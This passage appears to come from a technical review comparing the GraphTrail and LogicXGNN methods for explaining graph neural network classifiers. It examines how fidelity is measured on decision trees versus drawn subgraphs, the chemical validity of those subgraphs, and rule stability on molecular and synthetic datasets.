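Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LOGICXGNN*, object that researchers measure the fidelity of such rules, meaning how well they reproduce the classifier's decisions, on the trees and not on the drawings. They write in their introduction that GraphTrail reached 66% on Mutagenicity although none of its subgraphs was chemically valid. Their detailed results, averaged over three runs, are different:

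| GraphTrail's results | Mutagenicity | BBBP |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity measured on the trees | 73.9% | 97.2% |
| Fidelity measured on the drawn subgraphs | 65.9% | 50.0% |
| Valid subgraphs | 61.9% | 0% |

The 66% therefore seems to be the fidelity of the drawings, and most of the Mutagenicity drawings were valid. The stronger statement may refer to a single simplified set of rules that the paper shows in a figure. The BBBP results support the criticism much better, because the rules looked almost perfect when measured on the trees, yet no drawn subgraph was valid. The fidelity measure for the drawings weights the classes to offset their unequal sizes, so 50% is no better than assigning every molecule to one class.

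When Geng and colleagues consulted GraphTrail's developers, the developers agreed that impossible subgraphs can occur, such as a ring containing a hydrogen atom, and said they had redrawn the published ones by hand. They said the problem doesn't affect fidelity, because the fidelity calculation uses the trees. Geng and colleagues traced the problem to a function that matches atoms to nodes by their position in a list, a step that a comment in GraphTrail's own code marks as incorrect.

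The reply is right about the rules, and a better drawing function might fix much of the problem. But users read the drawings, so the fidelity of the trees doesn't show whether the explanation users see is accurate. On Mutagenicity, after Geng and colleagues removed the invalid subgraphs, the remaining rules correctly covered 78% of the non-mutagenic molecules and none of the mutagenic ones.

Their own method, LogicXGNN, takes its patterns from real graphs, so all of its subgraphs are valid. It describes each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by which of a few embedding values exceed a threshold. A decision tree then combines these patterns into rules. The final explanations had a fidelity of 81% on Mutagenicity and 85% on BBBP. About 67% of its Mutagenicity subgraphs appeared in all three runs, compared with 38% for GraphTrail. Each run trained a new classifier, so some of the variation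 may reflect real differences between the classifiers.

Rules can express conditions that a set of patterns can't, such as "none of these motifs". In the synthetic dataset BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three motifs: a house, a wheel and a grid. A set of all three motifs would cover every graph in the class, but it would also cover a graph with only a house, which belongs to class 0. Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN recovered the complete rule. But the classifier labeled only 80.5% of the graphs correctly, and LogicXGNN builds its rules from the training graphs that the classifier labels correctly. The recovered rule may therefore describe the dataset better than it describes the classifier's mistakes.
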